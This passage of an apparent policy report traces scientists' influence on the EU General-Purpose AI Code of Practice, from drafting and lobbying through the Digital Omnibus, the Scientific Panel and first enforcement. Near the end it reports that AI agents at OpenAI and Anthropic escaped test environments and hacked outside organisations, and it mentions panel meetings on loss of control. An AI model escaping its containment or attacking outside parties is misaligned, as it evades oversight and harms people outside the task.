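On 25 June 2025, Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell and others wrote to the Commission, urging it not to weaken the Code under industry pressure. The Commission published the final text 15 days later. The chairs had released no draft since March, so outsiders cannot tell which changes came after the letter. Outside evaluation was already in the March draft, and discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. At most, the letter may have helped the Commission resist late demands for cuts. In advice to the Commission that was not part of the Code,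 the safety chairs endorsed a recent call by "a group of AI experts", probably a reference to this letter, for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Research in the Code

The chairs could draw on plenty of research, including some of their own. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk of FLI, Bommasani and four colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing systemic risks. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, or discrimination and bias. They rated three measures highest: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these were effective in each of the four risk areas studied, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination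 of measures.

All three measures are in the Code. For two of them, this is little evidence that the survey had influence, because Article 55 already required providers to report incidents and assess risks. The inclusion of outside audits is better evidence, since the Act did not clearly require them. But the first draft of the Code, published in November 2024 at about the same time as the survey, already included outside testing. Bommasani was also vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, which did not write the rules on outside evaluation. The survey shows that experts broadly supported what the chairs were doing, but not that it influenced them.

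The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chairs, had less visible influence on the Code than one might expect. In the second draft, the chairs named its interim version as one of four international documents that could help show whether a risk was widely recognised. In the third, they took their definitions of "fully open" and "open-weight" models from the 2025 edition. The final chapter does not mention the report. It may still have influenced the chairs, especially Bengio, but much of the list of risks also matches the Act's preamble and earlier international agreements. CDT cited the report to criticise the third draft, saying that it recognised privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks while the chairs had made privacy optional and left out environmental risk. The last claim was overstated, because the draft's optional list did include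 risks to the environment.

Research influenced the Code most clearly in cybersecurity, which Bengio's group handled. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, ranks defences by the attackers they can stop. The European Commission's text of the third draft required providers to reach at least RAND's third level. The final chapter drops the label but describes the same kind of attacker: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. RAND's definition is nearly identical, with the budget in dollars. The unusual details, the timing and the chairs' reference to RAND all suggest that the chapter's description came from the report. The Act's drafters had asked only for "adequate" protection, and researchers supplied the content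 of the rule.

### Who had the chairs' attention

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, investigated the drafting through interviews and lobbying papers. Kroet reported their findings for Euronews in spring 2025, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Fifteen US technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, were among those invited to the providers' workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups, publishers and small firms had much less access, and in workshops they could often do little more than vote for questions with emojis. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. They also complained that consultants who supported the AI Office's work on the Code had commercial interests in the AI industry.

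The Commission denied favouring anyone and said all participants had the same opportunity to take part. That is hard to accept because its own timetable set aside special workshops for providers. There was a practical reason for these workshops, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra ones for civil society and for companies that build on the models. But by then the chairs were starting the last round. Google had the opposite complaint, that other participants outweighed the developers who knew the technology. Developers were a small minority of the 1,000 participants, but a private meeting with the chairs gives a participant more influence than a large online meeting does.

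The chairs' explanations for their changes are better evidence of influence than records of who had access to them. In the third draft, the chairs removed a regular check on whether companies were following their own safety frameworks, after complaints about paperwork, mainly from providers. They also dropped the requirement that companies always publish their frameworks and safety reports, saying this fit the Act more closely. The final text brings back a compliance check, normally once a year, but requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

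The US government also applied pressure through its mission to the EU, which sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in April 2025. The letter cannot have caused the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list, because the chairs had already made that change public in March. Despite the letter, the chairs also kept outside evaluation, which providers had resisted since the first draft.

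## July 2025 to December 2026: calls for delay, signatures and first enforcement

A week before the Commission published the final Code, business leaders asked it to postpone the rules that the Code explains. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept to the timetable for general-purpose models. The AI Office began enforcing the general-purpose rules in August 2026.

### The campaign to stop the clock

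On 3 July 2025, a group of European business leaders asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed the original 50 signatories by employer. The initiative's own copy now has 58, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral.

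The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" that made it harder for European industry to use AI on the scale that global competition requires, but they did not oppose AI regulation as such. They argued that a pause would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. They wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the general-purpose rules, due in August 2025. They pointed out that the general-purpose rules were only a month away and the Commission had still not released the Code.

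The complaint about the Code was fair, but it stopped applying a week later, when the Commission published the text. That left companies 23 days before the duties began. Most signatories also had little direct stake in the general-purpose rules. Airlines, banks and supermarkets use AI models but rarely develop them, although Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs do. The high-risk rules mattered more to a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers.

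In late June, CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had separately called for a pause. Poland had suggested one to other governments that month, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The Commission refused on 4 July. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters. But he also said the Commission might delay putting the Code into effect until the end of 2025, and another spokesperson said all options remained open for the planned package to simplify EU digital law. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was ruling out a general grace period only "at this stage".

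On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, sent the Commission EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed any delay. The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. Some companies wanted a delay because technical standards were late, but the signatories argued that industry was mainly responsible for this. They also said civil society had long criticised the Code as "heavily influenced by industry".

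Their letter came five days after the Commission's refusal, so it cannot have caused the refusal. They were trying to influence the simplification package, which the Commission had not yet proposed.

### Who signed the Code

By 1 August 2025, more than 20 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had asked the Commission weeks earlier to postpone the rules behind the Code. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe.

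Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also cited the business leaders' letter and predicted that such overreach would hold back European companies wanting to build on advanced models. The legal objection has some merit, because the Act does not clearly require the outside evaluation that the chairs had included, though signing was voluntary.

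xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation. So the chapter that Bengio, Samwald and Schaake had overseen, with the most demanding duties in the Code, was the one that xAI was willing to accept.

The signatures made the chairs' text a common reference for most of the leading Western developers. The signatures are weaker evidence that the chairs changed what those companies do, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had their own safety frameworks and all signatories could expect an easier relationship with the AI Office.

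### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act were law by the end of July 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), certain high-risk rules will now start in December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products will start in August 2028. The first group, which covers uses such as hiring, had been due in August 2026, so the companies won a 16-month delay for it instead of the two years they had wanted.

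The EU left the main duties, the compute threshold and the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The duties had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission's November proposal would have the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, without changing the duties of model providers.

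The two sets of rules were probably treated differently because the Code was ready and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not. The Commission gave the late standards as its reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and even opponents of a delay agreed that the standards were late. The chairs deserve some credit, because finishing the Code removed one of the main arguments for postponing the general-purpose rules. Their influence in this case came from delivering a usable text, and a weaker one might have served the purpose equally well.

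The general-purpose duties were also already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and suspending a duty is harder than delaying its start. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the power to impose fines was still more than eight months away, and the EU could have postponed it without changing the duties.

Fewer companies stood to gain from a delay for general-purpose models, which may also have mattered. The safety chairs had written their chapter for a small number of providers, while the high-risk rules affect recruiters, banks, manufacturers and many other businesses. Those few providers include some of the world's richest companies, which can lobby effectively, but most had signed the Code and so had a weaker case for needing more time.

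There is little sign that scientists' advocacy decided the outcome. The letter from Hinton and others on 25 June was about keeping the Code strong. The academics who wrote on 9 July opposed any delay to the Act, but the EU still postponed the high-risk rules. If their letter had been decisive, it should have protected those rules too. Scientists' warnings may have made it harder to argue for relaxing the rules on the most powerful models, but nobody involved in the decision has said so on record.

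### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act gave scientists a permanent role in enforcement through the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's call for applications, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. At least 80% of members had to come from the EU or from the associated EFTA countries, such as Norway. The Commission appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

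Members serve in a personal capacity, take no instructions and publish declarations of interest. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, most work at universities, and others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code are now members: Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know better than almost anyone what the Code was meant to do. They may also have to advise on whether measures they wrote are working, which is awkward even for someone with no financial interest in the answer.

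The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert". By a simple majority, members can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it belongs in the upper tier. The panel cannot give companies orders, but after an alert the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, ask for measures to reduce the risk or place the model in the upper tier. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

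The panel does not appear to have issued any alert by early December 2026. The European Commission mentioned none in its account of the panel's November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But the panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October, it held a special meeting on loss of control, how far people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission says the panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

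This is unusually direct evidence of scientists' influence, because the officials who received the advice have acknowledged it. But these officials have an interest in showing that the new panel is useful, and they have not said which questions came from its members. The panel's meeting did cover the difficulty of monitoring new models, and in November the Commission asked the two companies about that. However, the AI Office works closely with the panel and may have chosen the subject itself.

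### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to the movement and that its agenda held "increasing sway" there. He contrasted it with an older tradition of AI ethics that focuses on human rights.

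Rights groups had already raised a wider objection. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticised the movement's reliance on "impartial calculations" and what it saw as a narrow view of human reason, but did not discuss the AI Office. The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly to Bertuzzi.

The charge is plausible but hard to test. A "link" might mean a past job at an organisation that received money from effective altruists, or merely attendance at a conference. Even strong links would not show that they changed officials' decisions. Better evidence would be a decision that neglected fundamental rights when the law gave officials a free choice.

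The record so far is mixed. The AI Office's first known questions to the most advanced providers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring but not discrimination, which fits the criticism. However, the independent chairs, not officials, had made the assessment of discrimination optional. The AI Office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The panel's planned work covers manipulation and "socio-technical risks" as well as weapons and loss of control.

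Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The safety chairs had supported a call for 100 in the safety unit, so scientists got much less than they wanted on staffing. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the hiring difficulties partly to slow procedures and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute could pay more than normal civil service salaries. Recruits to the AI Office must also be EU citizens.

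### First enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Questions about copyright went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

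These requests suggest that the AI Office relies on the chairs' work. Its question about outside evaluators is the strongest evidence, because that duty came mainly from the Code. Its question about protection against theft is weaker evidence, because Article 55 already required cybersecurity.

The lawyer Mätzler, who represents GPAI providers and has dealt with the AI Office directly, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If this account is right, the AI Office now judges non-signatories by the chairs' chapters too.

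The Commission has also begun to publish detailed guidance on the chairs' wording. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It covers four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. Although the code is voluntary, the analysis applies the methods lawyers use to interpret legislation, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, and turns the result into a checklist for providers.

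The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the safety chairs had asked. Their request may have prompted this, but so may the Act itself, which extends the EU's whistleblower law to breaches of its rules.

The hardest case so far began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission also asked how many such incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

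On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies".

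The companies may have a strong legal defence. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies because the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this view, since it covers risks from developing a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so the chairs' measures are an obvious standard for judging the companies' conduct. But the chairs could not extend the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission cannot fine either company for them, even if they clearly broke the Code.

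Some scientists want the Commission to use all its powers. In November, Stuart Russell and other researchers joined two members of the European Parliament and several campaign groups in an open letter asking EU leaders for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.
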